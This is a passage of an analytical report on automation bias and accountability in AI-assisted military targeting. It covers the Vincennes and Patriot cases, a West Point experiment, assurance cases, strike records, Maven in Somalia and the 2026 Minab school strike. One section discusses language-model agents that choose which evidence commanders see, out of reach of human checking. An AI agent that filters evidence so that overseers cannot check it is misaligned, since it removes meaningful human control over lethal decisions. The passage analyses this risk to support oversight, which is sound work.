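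Even the first official account repeated the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had described the airliner as diving and outside its normal corridor.

Ordering the Patriot crews to trust the machine less might have saved the aircraft over Iraq, because they needed another source to compare with its classification. The same order would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the Vincennes, where the adviser needed to look at his screen.

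### Authority to disagree

One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and told the captain that the aircraft was possibly commercial. The captain raised his hand in acknowledgment, and the engagement continued. The officer's remark did not oblige anyone to recheck the altitude or the identification. A staff can give such doubts some effect by requiring a quick check of one named fact whenever a reviewer objects, if there is time.

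Formal permission to object also has little effect if procedures discourage objections. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organization might order its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. That order would then cause errors whatever the operators' own biases, and training the operators would not remove the cause.

The number of outputs that reviewers reject is a simple sign of whether they use their authority. If earlier tests suggest that 2 percent of outputs are wrong, reviewers should reject about 20 of every 1,000. If they reject none, they may be approving outputs out of habit or the software may have improved, and the staff should find out which. If they reject 200, the software may have become worse or they may be discarding good outputs.

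### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, of the 529 they had contacted through a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university.

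The comparison group came from an experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. As Kahn and colleagues summarize it, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to be overconfident. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered the quiz questions about AI correctly.

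Participants in both studies had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shapes of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which was right or wrong at random, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Each participant completed ten rounds, and the main analysis uses the five easier ones, in which the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft.

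| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

By either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to wrong advice. The figures of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public are more useful, because the lower pair includes rounds in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The uncertainty is considerable, with 95 percent intervals of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

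Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot show that it does. The public scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the researchers adjust for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took part three years later, when AI was more familiar.

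The figures for algorithm aversion probably count more than aversion. The researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, so there should be about 519 easier rounds with AI advice. The study reports 516, so it appears to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias does not hold. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from other reasons for keeping an answer.

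Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so relying on the description did not help the cadets. In service, the same habit would help them if claims about testing were true, but make them easier to mislead if a vendor exaggerated.

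The experiment also leaves out errors of omission, real consequences and experienced officers. It suggests that future officers do not necessarily defer to AI, but its percentages are weak evidence of how a tired targeting staff would perform.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often try to improve how people rely on an output by displaying reasons for it, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to a launcher label. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encouraged users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were simplistic or mentally demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI.

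A test that counts only correct decisions can hide an increase in the number of wrong outputs people accept. Suppose a detector labels 100 images and gets 90 right. Without explanations, analysts accept 84 of the right labels and reject five of the ten wrong ones, so they make 89 correct decisions. With explanations, they accept 89 of the right labels but reject only two of the wrong ones, for 91 correct decisions. The vendor can truthfully report that explanations improved decisions, although analysts now act on eight wrong labels instead of five. Testers should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong outputs separately.

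An explanation is most useful when the analyst can check it against another source. For example, an analyst can check "six trucks unloaded on May 3" against a video, but "strong resemblance to known missile stores" only restates the score in words.

### When an agent selects the data

Reviewers may never learn about evidence that software leaves out. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this problem becomes fundamental with language-model agents, programs that use a language model to plan steps and operate tools. Such an agent might attribute a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 to the same truck. It might send a drone for another look, or raise an area's threat rating because similar radar data preceded an earlier ambush.

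Davidovic's argument rests on the minimum condition that human judgment must form a meaningful part of the explanation of why a strike took place. It is not enough that someone could have prevented the strike. The explanation usually lies in the commander's intentions and the data about possible targets. But when an AI agent breaks those intentions down into smaller goals and chooses which data to combine and pass on, the person who approves the strike is reasoning about a selection that no person made.

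Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor. A police officer reports that the suspect resembles someone seen near a murder and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but an innocent person is accused because of how the officer selected the evidence. Davidovic thinks testing the agent beforehand does not solve the problem, because developers are too far removed from the eventual strike. Supervising the agent in real time would require another AI tool, since people could not keep up.

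The best argument for letting an AI agent select what a commander sees is that commanders have always depended on other people to do this. The captain of the Vincennes knew only part of what was on his crew's screens, and Crowe wrote that commanders cannot double-check every piece of data in battle. Without an agent, usually no one reads every report. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his forces often left information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. An agent that reads every report could pass on a note about a clinic that nobody would otherwise have opened.

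Davidovic could answer that a subordinate can exercise human judgment and take responsibility for it, while an agent can do neither. This difference matters for accountability, but it does not show that the agent's selection is less accurate.

The strength of Davidovic's argument also depends heavily on whether people can see what was left out. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and an analyst can search the documents that an agent left out of a target folder. But an agent that directs drones also influences which places are filmed, and an analyst cannot search video that was never recorded. The argument is therefore much stronger against this kind of agent. It is unclear how much armed forces use such agents, as Davidovic acknowledges.

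Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and proposes new testing methods, safeguards that do not depend on a language model's interpretation, and limits on how far removed human judgment may be from the outcome. Davidovic also advises against making human control the central safeguard. This holds even if agents select data better than overworked analysts do, because a person who sees only the agent's selection cannot independently check it.

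Testers can measure how well an agent selects reports for a commander. They could place 100 reports that contradict a target identification among thousands of others and count how many the agent passes on. If it passes on 92, the commander will not see the other eight, even by carefully reading everything the agent sends.

### Measures that improve reliance

Analysts can record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Suppose a detector is right on 90 percent of images and an analyst on 80 percent, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible labels. In 100 images, they agree on 74, including two that both get wrong, and disagree on 26, which the staff can examine more closely. If the analyst instead sees the machine's label first and accepts it in half of the 26 cases where they would have disagreed, they agree on six wrong labels rather than two.

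The evidence for this measure is indirect. Romeo and Conti's review supports independent verification in general, but all participants in the West Point experiment answered before they saw the advice, so it could not compare answering before the advice with answering after it. Even after answering first, the cadets switched to wrong advice about one time in 12. Recording the first answer also lets staff count later how often people abandoned a right answer and how often the machine corrected a wrong one.

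Displays should show the facts that could overturn a decision. The large screens that the Vincennes captain used could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe recommended examining a way to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. For a building, a comparable display would show the date of the last observation and any unresolved objection next to the label. Crowe's recommendation comes from an accident investigation, which can identify a missing fact but cannot prove that displaying it would have changed the outcome.

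Training should include the tasks that automation normally handles, because the Patriot officers lost skills they rarely practiced. It should also use the actual tool and include its known errors. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military and AI education, but they do not show which part of that education helps.

A staff can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in exercises. If they catch 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 46 to 72 percent. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that seeing errors more often may also keep reviewers alert, although their review did not test planted errors on a targeting staff. The exercise has to use the normal workload and time limits, because a catch rate from ten-minute reviews is a poor guide to what the same people will notice in 20 seconds.

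## Records and independent review

Planted errors show how well reviewers perform in exercises. To find out what went wrong in a real strike, an investigator who was not present has to reconstruct what the staff saw, what they believed and who objected. This requires records, because memory is unreliable. The crew of the Vincennes remembered the aircraft descending, and investigators could correct them only because the ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft's altitude.

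Investigators need different records depending on whether an error started in the data behind a model, in how a system combines software and people, or in how one case was handled.

### Datasets and models

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that the makers of a dataset answer a fixed list of questions in writing. The questions cover why and how they collected the data, what it leaves out, how they labeled it, which uses are unsuitable and who maintains it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card lists the intended uses and those the developers ruled out, describes the test data, and reports results separately for different conditions.

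The datasheet for a launcher detector might state that all the training images came from deserts in daylight, and the model card might give a miss rate of 2 percent at noon and 18 percent at dusk. A headquarters about to move into snowy mountains could then see that nobody has tested the detector in those conditions.

The developer usually writes both documents, so a buyer should check a sample of the data. If the datasheet claims that 1 percent of labels are wrong, the buyer can relabel 200 images and expect about two errors. Ten errors would almost never occur by chance at that rate, so the buyer would have good reason to distrust the datasheet.

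### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured written argument, with its evidence, that a system is acceptable for a defined use. Safety engineers have long written such arguments for aircraft and nuclear plants, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires them from contractors under its Defence Standard 00-56. The 2025 framework for assuring AI-enabled military systems also works from explicit claims. This fragment concerns the launcher detector:

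| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | In daylight over desert, the detector will cause fewer than 1 in 100 harmless trucks to enter a target folder as launchers |
| Argument | This happens only if the detector mislabels a truck and an analyst accepts the label. If the detector mislabels under 2 percent and analysts reject at least half of the wrong labels, under 1 percent get through |
| Claim A | The detector mislabels under 2 percent of harmless trucks |
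| Evidence for A | 150 harmless trucks, each filmed on a separate flight, and no wrong labels |
| Claim B | Analysts reject at least half of the wrong labels |
| Evidence for B | They rejected 30 of 50 planted errors at normal workload |
| Assumptions | The enemy has not changed its camouflage, and the unit uses the version that testers examined |

The evidence for claim A is just sufficient, because 150 trials without an error give an upper bound of 2 percent. The evidence for claim B is insufficient, because with only 50 planted errors the true catch rate could be as low as 46 percent. Then 54 percent of wrong labels would get through, and 2 percent times 54 percent is 1.08 percent, slightly above the limit. The developer can run a larger exercise, in which 60 catches out of 100 would just be enough, or make a weaker main claim.

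A reader of only the two test reports would probably miss this gap, because both results look good. The unit can also use the assumptions to recognize when the case no longer applies, for example after a software update.

### A record of one decision

For a single strike, the record should let a reviewer retrieve what the decision-makers saw and follow how they got from there to approval. This one-page example concerns the fictional warehouse:

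| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Strike the warehouse at 02:00 on May 9. Approved May 8, 16:40 |
| Claim relied on | The enemy is storing missile parts in this building now |
| Location | Marked on an image of May 6, on which the informant also pointed out the building |
| Sources, by date of observation | Informant saw crates, May 2. Drone video of trucks unloading, May 3, 5 and 7 |
| Shared origins | An allied report of May 6 repeats the informant and does not count |
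| Software | Site classifier, version 4.2. Language-model summary, with version and prompt stored |
| Inputs | Image of May 6, 14:10. All 40 folder documents as they stood on May 8, 09:00 |
| Score | "Missile store, 0.90." In the last test on similar sites, 75 percent of labels with this score were right |
| Protected places | Clinic across the road. Staff searched the no-strike list and the health register on May 8 but did not ask aid groups |
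| Collateral damage estimate | Up to two civilians, if the clinic's night staff stay on the far side of the building |
| Evidence against | A furniture company rented the building in March |
| Dissent | Analyst Lane: the trucks may be carrying furniture |
| Answer to dissent | Video of May 3 to 7 shows no furniture deliveries. Lane replies that the company may not have opened yet |
| Reason for approval | The informant and the video are separate sources, and the parts may move within days |
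| Approver | Colonel Marsh, who read the summary and the lease and watched the May 7 video |
| Cancel if | A furniture delivery arrives, or civilians come within the weapon's reach |

A reviewer can dispute this decision using only the written record. At the delivery rates assumed earlier, 30 percent of days for a furniture warehouse and 1 percent for a missile store, five days without a delivery multiply the odds of a missile store by about 5.7 (0.99^5 / 0.7^5). But if the company has not opened, nobody would expect deliveries, and those five days barely change the odds. Lane raised this point, and no entry shows that anyone tried to find out the opening date. The staff should have held the strike until someone had checked.

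The stored inputs matter because the software will change. An investigator who starts six months after a strike may find a much newer model on the staff's computers, and running it on the old folder would not show what Colonel Marsh read.

Staffs should also keep records of strikes they considered and rejected. Without these records, an investigator cannot tell whether commanders reject weak cases or approve everything.

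### What happened and why

Most of the page comes from a log, a list of events that software stores automatically. A log can show that Marsh opened the summary at 16:12, the classifier gave a score of 0.90 and the approval followed at 16:40, but not whether the score persuaded Marsh or whether Marsh would have approved the strike without it. To capture that, Marsh has to write down a reason before the result is known, because people tend to remember their doubts differently once they know whether a building held sofas or missiles.

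Written reasons can be mistaken or dishonest, so a reviewer should compare them with the log. If Marsh claims to have watched the video but the log shows that nobody opened the file, the reviewer should give that reason little weight. A language model's explanation of its own recommendation cannot replace Marsh's reason, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

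Reviews of strikes can have the same gap. The Intercept (2019) criticized a finding that people killed in an American strike in Somalia were associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The finding mentioned "circumstantial factors" but did not explain what they were or what "associated" meant, so nobody outside the military could check it.

### What makes a review independent

A reviewer is independent if the people under review do not control the reviewer's career, evidence or conclusions. An officer from another command may have no stake in the outcome but still depend on the strike team to choose which files to hand over. A human rights group can publish whatever it finds but usually cannot see the drone video.

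The reviews of a strike in Gaza had some of these forms of independence but not others. On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars of the aid group World Central Kitchen and killed seven people. A fact-finding body of the Israeli General Staff, outside the unit's chain of command but inside the military, reported within days, and the army dismissed two officers. World Central Kitchen demanded an outside inquiry. Australia, which had lost a citizen, appointed Mark Binskin, a former chief of its defence force, as a special adviser. He did not answer to the Israeli army, but he had no power to compel evidence and relied on Israel's cooperation. He concluded that the strike was a mistake, not a deliberate attack on the charity.

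### Review before use

Program offices want their systems to enter service, so Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to give a separate judgment. The armed services run most operational tests, but the director's office approves test plans for major programs, assesses the results and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

In a May 2025 memorandum, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected the cuts to save about $300 million a year. Some of the work may have been redundant, since the services still have their own testers, but those testers belong to the services that want the equipment. If the smaller office oversees as many programs as before, each will get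 about half as much staff time. The office also still has to update the manual that excludes language models.

Military lawyers review weapons before use and targets before strikes. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with their independent legal advice, although a commander may reject that advice. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The statute still protects a lawyer's right to object, but military lawyers may now see objecting as riskier for their careers.

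### Review after harm

After a report of civilian deaths, the responsible command first assesses whether its forces probably caused them. If so, it may appoint an officer to investigate how. The command controls both steps, though it also has access to the video, the logs and the witnesses.

Military and outside counts of civilian deaths can differ greatly. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, February 2020) reported that Airwars put the number of civilians killed in Somalia since 2007 at 71 to 139, while US Africa Command had acknowledged two. Neither figure is definitive, because drone crews cannot see under roofs or interview families, and relatives and local reporters may not know, or may not want to say, that a dead man was a fighter. An independent reviewer with access to both kinds of evidence could settle cases that neither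 side can settle alone.

The two acknowledged deaths were of a woman and her young daughter in a 2018 drone strike. The Intercept (2023) published the military's investigation of that strike, the first such document about a drone strike in Africa to become public. The investigators found that the strike team had followed standard procedures. That finding protects the team, but it should also have raised the question of whether the procedures were adequate.

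Inspectors general are further removed from the commands. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to both the Secretary and Congress. The Secretary can block some inquiries on national security grounds but must notify Congress. Lieutenant General Said, who reviewed the Kabul strike at the Secretary's request, was the Air Force Inspector General and a serving officer. President Trump removed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025.

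#### The plan of 2022 and the cuts of 2025

The Kabul strike and press investigations of earlier strikes led Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin to approve the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. Its 11 objectives included creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and train staffs, placing specialists at the combatant commands, setting common rules for assessing harm, and building a shared data system. A department instruction made much of the plan standing policy in December 2023.

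The shared data mattered for assurance because if each command counts civilian deaths differently, nobody can compare their error rates or notice that the same software fault has caused harm in two regions.

In 2025 the department cut the staff who did this work and tried to close the center. The public also received less information. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), published by the antiwar news site Antiwar.com, reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026), from a think tank with very different politics, also finds that some announcements now omit casualties and even the area of the strike. Meanwhile the campaign grew, from 48 strikes under President Biden to 132 in 2025 alone, by Long War Journal's count.

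Some work on reducing civilian harm continues. US Central Command held a symposium on the subject in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carried Bloomberg's reporting. A symposium can improve methods, but outsiders cannot learn from it how many civilians a strike killed.

### What the 2027 defense bills would compel

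Congress can demand records that a command would rather withhold, such as those from the still unpublished inquiry into the school strike in Minab. Both chambers included such demands in their drafts of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027.

The House provision would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final Minab report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so the 30 days would not begin as long as it says the inquiry is continuing. AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (June 2026) noted that investigators were believed to have finished in May. The Straits Times reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months, while a Pentagon official maintained that it was continuing.

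The Senate committee's version avoids that problem by tying travel funds to delivery of the records. Hegseth's office could spend no more than 25 percent of its travel funds until he submitted "unredacted civilian harm investigations" with all relevant supporting documents. Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026) lists the Minab strike and three strikes in Yemen in 2025. At an even rate of spending, a quarter of the budget would last three months, after which the office could not spend more on travel until he complied. An office that expects the records to be damaging may still choose to withhold them.

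Both provisions send the material to lawmakers but do not guarantee publication. They also cover only a few named strikes, so they would not create a general duty to disclose. "Supporting documents" could include model versions, scores and logs if someone kept them.

A separate House provision may do more for future records. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, the bill would set up a Pentagon-wide program to identify, track, analyze and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A targeting cell that found a faulty label could then warn other users of the same model, if the rules count a wrong label as an incident.

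None of these provisions was law at the start of December 2026, and Congress had not agreed on a final text. The House had passed its version in July, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its own. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after Thanksgiving that leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version. They can drop or weaken any of these provisions, and all of them lapse if the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts intense oversight of the Pentagon from the incoming Democratic majorities, who could also subpoena the reports.

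Contractors hold some of the relevant records because they build and maintain the software. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reports that Trump has directed federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information about their work. The administration may therefore be able to hinder lawmakers who are investigating it and want a model's test results from a vendor.

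### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published the first public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after an American force began using AI for targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Somalia, where Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived at Baledogle air base in December 2017. That date comes from Katrina Manson's book on the project.

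Airwars builds its database from official announcements, local media and social media, along with older records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's article, gives these figures for alleged US strikes:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
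| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths came from a rise in the rate to 0.52 per strike.

That higher rate is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

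The counts also depend on which reports Airwars includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions for the whole campaign since 2007. Yet the two minimums in the comparison total 104 for only four of those years. The newer analysis must use revised data or a broader category of strikes, and a broader category probably includes more cases in which another force was responsible.

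#### Changes that came at the same time

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and no civilians would be harmed. The administration relaxed that standard, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who led US special operations forces in Africa until 2017, told The Intercept in 2019 that the burden of proof for targeting had changed.

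Each of these changes could have raised civilian deaths without AI. They could also hide a benefit from the software. If the looser rules alone would have led to civilian casualties in one strike in four, a rate of one in five would mean the software had helped. The earlier period is also mixed, because about nine of its 24 months fell under the new rules. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven would remove part of the problem but would leave fewer strikes to compare.

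The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. Its narrower finding, that no evidence shows AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is fair grounds for questioning vendors who claim such a benefit. Asked about the analysis, Palantir called its technology critical to protecting civilians, but its quoted answer includes no measurements. The same data also do not show that Maven made strikes more dangerous.

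#### Records that would settle the question

Shabibi (2026) notes in *Maven's dawn* that the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided remains classified. Releasing the number would help, but it would not show how much the algorithms contributed, because "aided" could cover anything from a label that prompted a strike to an on-screen box that nobody looked at.

During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in a strike on it. Two men died, and a third, a farm laborer named Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026.

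There was a vehicle, so the software may have been correct. It is unclear why anyone concluded that the vehicle was a threat. Records of the label, of what the operator told the commander, and of what else the commander knew would help explain this.

To compare many strikes, analysts would need the same details for each, including the software version, whether people had already found the target, the rules in force, the approver's rank, and a civilian-harm assessment made by the same method. They would also need comparable strikes without AI. A force could provide those by introducing a new tool in randomly chosen units a few months before the others, while keeping the rules the same for all.

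The sample would have to be large. If one in seven strikes without AI harms civilians and one in five strikes with AI does, analysts would need almost 700 strikes of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Airwars had 217 strikes in total. American forces carried out 132 strikes in Somalia in 2025 and at least 104 in the first 11 months of 2026, so analysts would have to combine data from several theaters. They would also need assessments that Africa Command no longer publishes.

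### Objections to keeping such records

Detailed records are dangerous if the enemy obtains them. The page on the warehouse reveals an informant's access, the drone's schedule and the classifier's weaknesses. Staff can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by storing informants' identities separately and letting cleared reviewers read the rest in a secure room. Secrecy is a much weaker argument against publishing totals, because the enemy can learn little about any sensor from a yearly count of strikes and civilian deaths. Africa Command released casualty estimates until 2025.

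Records also take time. Software can fill in the version, inputs, times and scores. If the remaining entries take eight minutes per target, 400 targets require 53 hours, or about seven eight-hour shifts. When the target is a launcher about to fire, an officer can state the reason for the strike over a recorded line and complete the written record afterwards, marking the later additions. If a warehouse has been on the target list for a month and the staff cannot spare eight minutes to explain the strike, they have probably not spent enough time checking it.

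Defensive paperwork is harder to prevent. People who fear blame write what will protect them, and a thick file can make a weak case look strong. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (2009). The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had been in service for decades, and they missed the fire hazard. Paul Brereton's inquiry into the conduct of Australian special forces in Afghanistan (2020) found credible information about 39 unlawful killings. It also found that soldiers had routinely embellished operational reports and sometimes invented them.

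More forms would not have prevented either failure. Records are more useful when they are short, when people write their reasons before the strike, and when an outsider checks a random sample against the logs and video. Commanders also need people to report errors without expecting punishment for honest mistakes. After aircraft accidents, American safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, while a separate inquiry examines legal responsibility. Strike reviews could be divided the same way, although families would learn only what was made public from the legal inquiry.

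The dissent field is a simple check on whether staff take the record seriously. If it is empty on all 400 pages, it is more likely that staff have learned to leave it blank than that they agreed every time.

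## The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) quotes a surviving teacher who said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and the second less than a minute later. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less to fetch their children.

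Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. A Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, also counts at least 123 children among more than 150 dead. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official toll from 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a fetus. Other Iranian figures are higher. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials gave a toll of at least 175. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. State media may have mistaken the earlier total of 168 for the number of children. Rescuers could not at first identify about 40 percent of the bodies, so early counts were unreliable.

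The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. The United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks, and the Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

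Evidence about the decision to strike is weaker because nearly all of it comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the Times, CNN and Bloomberg. Many other outlets repeated these accounts. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) and *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (Harici, 2026) both summarize a July 7 CNN report that relied on three people, so they do not independently confirm it. Some officials may also have spoken to more than one outlet.

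### A school recorded as a naval facility

The school building once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, whose navy still used the buildings next door. The Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labeled the school a military target when it passed its data to US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war. Centcom officers then created the strike coordinates. According to CNN's sources, the information was more than ten years old, so it may well have been correct when analysts entered it. Unlike in Belgrade, where the staff had marked the wrong building, the coordinates in Minab were apparently those of the intended building, but its use had changed.

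In March, investigators did not yet know how the old data had reached Centcom or whether the DIA had anything newer. *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, a Guardian article reprinted by Reader Supported News, cites a former senior defense official as saying that analysts designate targets years in advance and that an entry may go unreviewed until someone considers a strike. According to the Times, the DIA had also paid less attention to Iran's navy than to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

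The changes to the site are the best-established part of the case because commercial satellite images show them. The Times dates the fence between the school and the base to 2013–2016. Watchtowers disappeared and three public entrances opened. According to the analysis in the Los Angeles Times, the walls and entrances appeared complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Harici reports that an image from December 2025 shows dozens of children playing in the yard. The exact date the school opened there remains uncertain.

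Accounts differ on how separate the school was from the base. The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's report *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* says that Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress the school stood on an active Guard missile base. According to an AP assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the school was in the same walled compound as the base but fenced off from it. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from the town.

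A working school would not become a lawful target because of where it was or who its pupils' parents were. Even a correct record might not have kept the children safe, since weapons aimed at the buildings next door could also have harmed them. But staff would then have had to include the pupils in the collateral damage estimate, and could have chosen a smaller weapon or attacked at night.

#### The seven-year-old image and the 2019 note

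The Decoder, citing the Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. An image from about 2019 should already have shown the walls, the entrances and the play area, so its age alone does not explain the mistake. A reviewer who expected a base may have taken the soccer pitch for a place where sailors exercised. That is a guess, but reviewers of the Belgrade target made a similar mistake when they expected an office building and saw one. Comparing the 2019 image with an older one would have revealed the new wall.

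At least one American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that had no link to MIDB, the main target database. The Decoder's headline describes the note as identifying a school, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only remarks about modifications to the site. A remark about a new wall is much easier to leave for later than a report of a school. According to The Decoder, analysts also reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. It is unclear whether the analyst who wrote the note asked an organization authorized to change the record to update it.

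### How the site reached the strike list

Two more steps inside the targeting system could have stopped the strike. CNN's three sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that old records needed re-verification, and that senior commanders approved targets anyway. Two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason and said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. According to Harici, a target needed a senior officer's approval to join a strike list. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied this account.

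Aydogan reports that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order made sense for keeping locations current, since a launcher can move within hours and a base cannot. But a building can change its use without moving. If 500 fixed targets had ten-year-old records and 0.5 percent of such sites changed use each year, about 24 of those records would be wrong. A commander could not tell which 24 from an alert on all 500, so the alert would help only if staff then looked at new images. The number of first-day targets that carried such an alert is not public.

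US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By March 11 the total was 5,500, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalize targets.

Even so, 30 analysts spending half an hour on each site could have re-examined 1,000 sites in just over two eight-hour days. The Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. But analysts had thousands of records to update, and the final list may have reached them late.

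#### Selection through Maven

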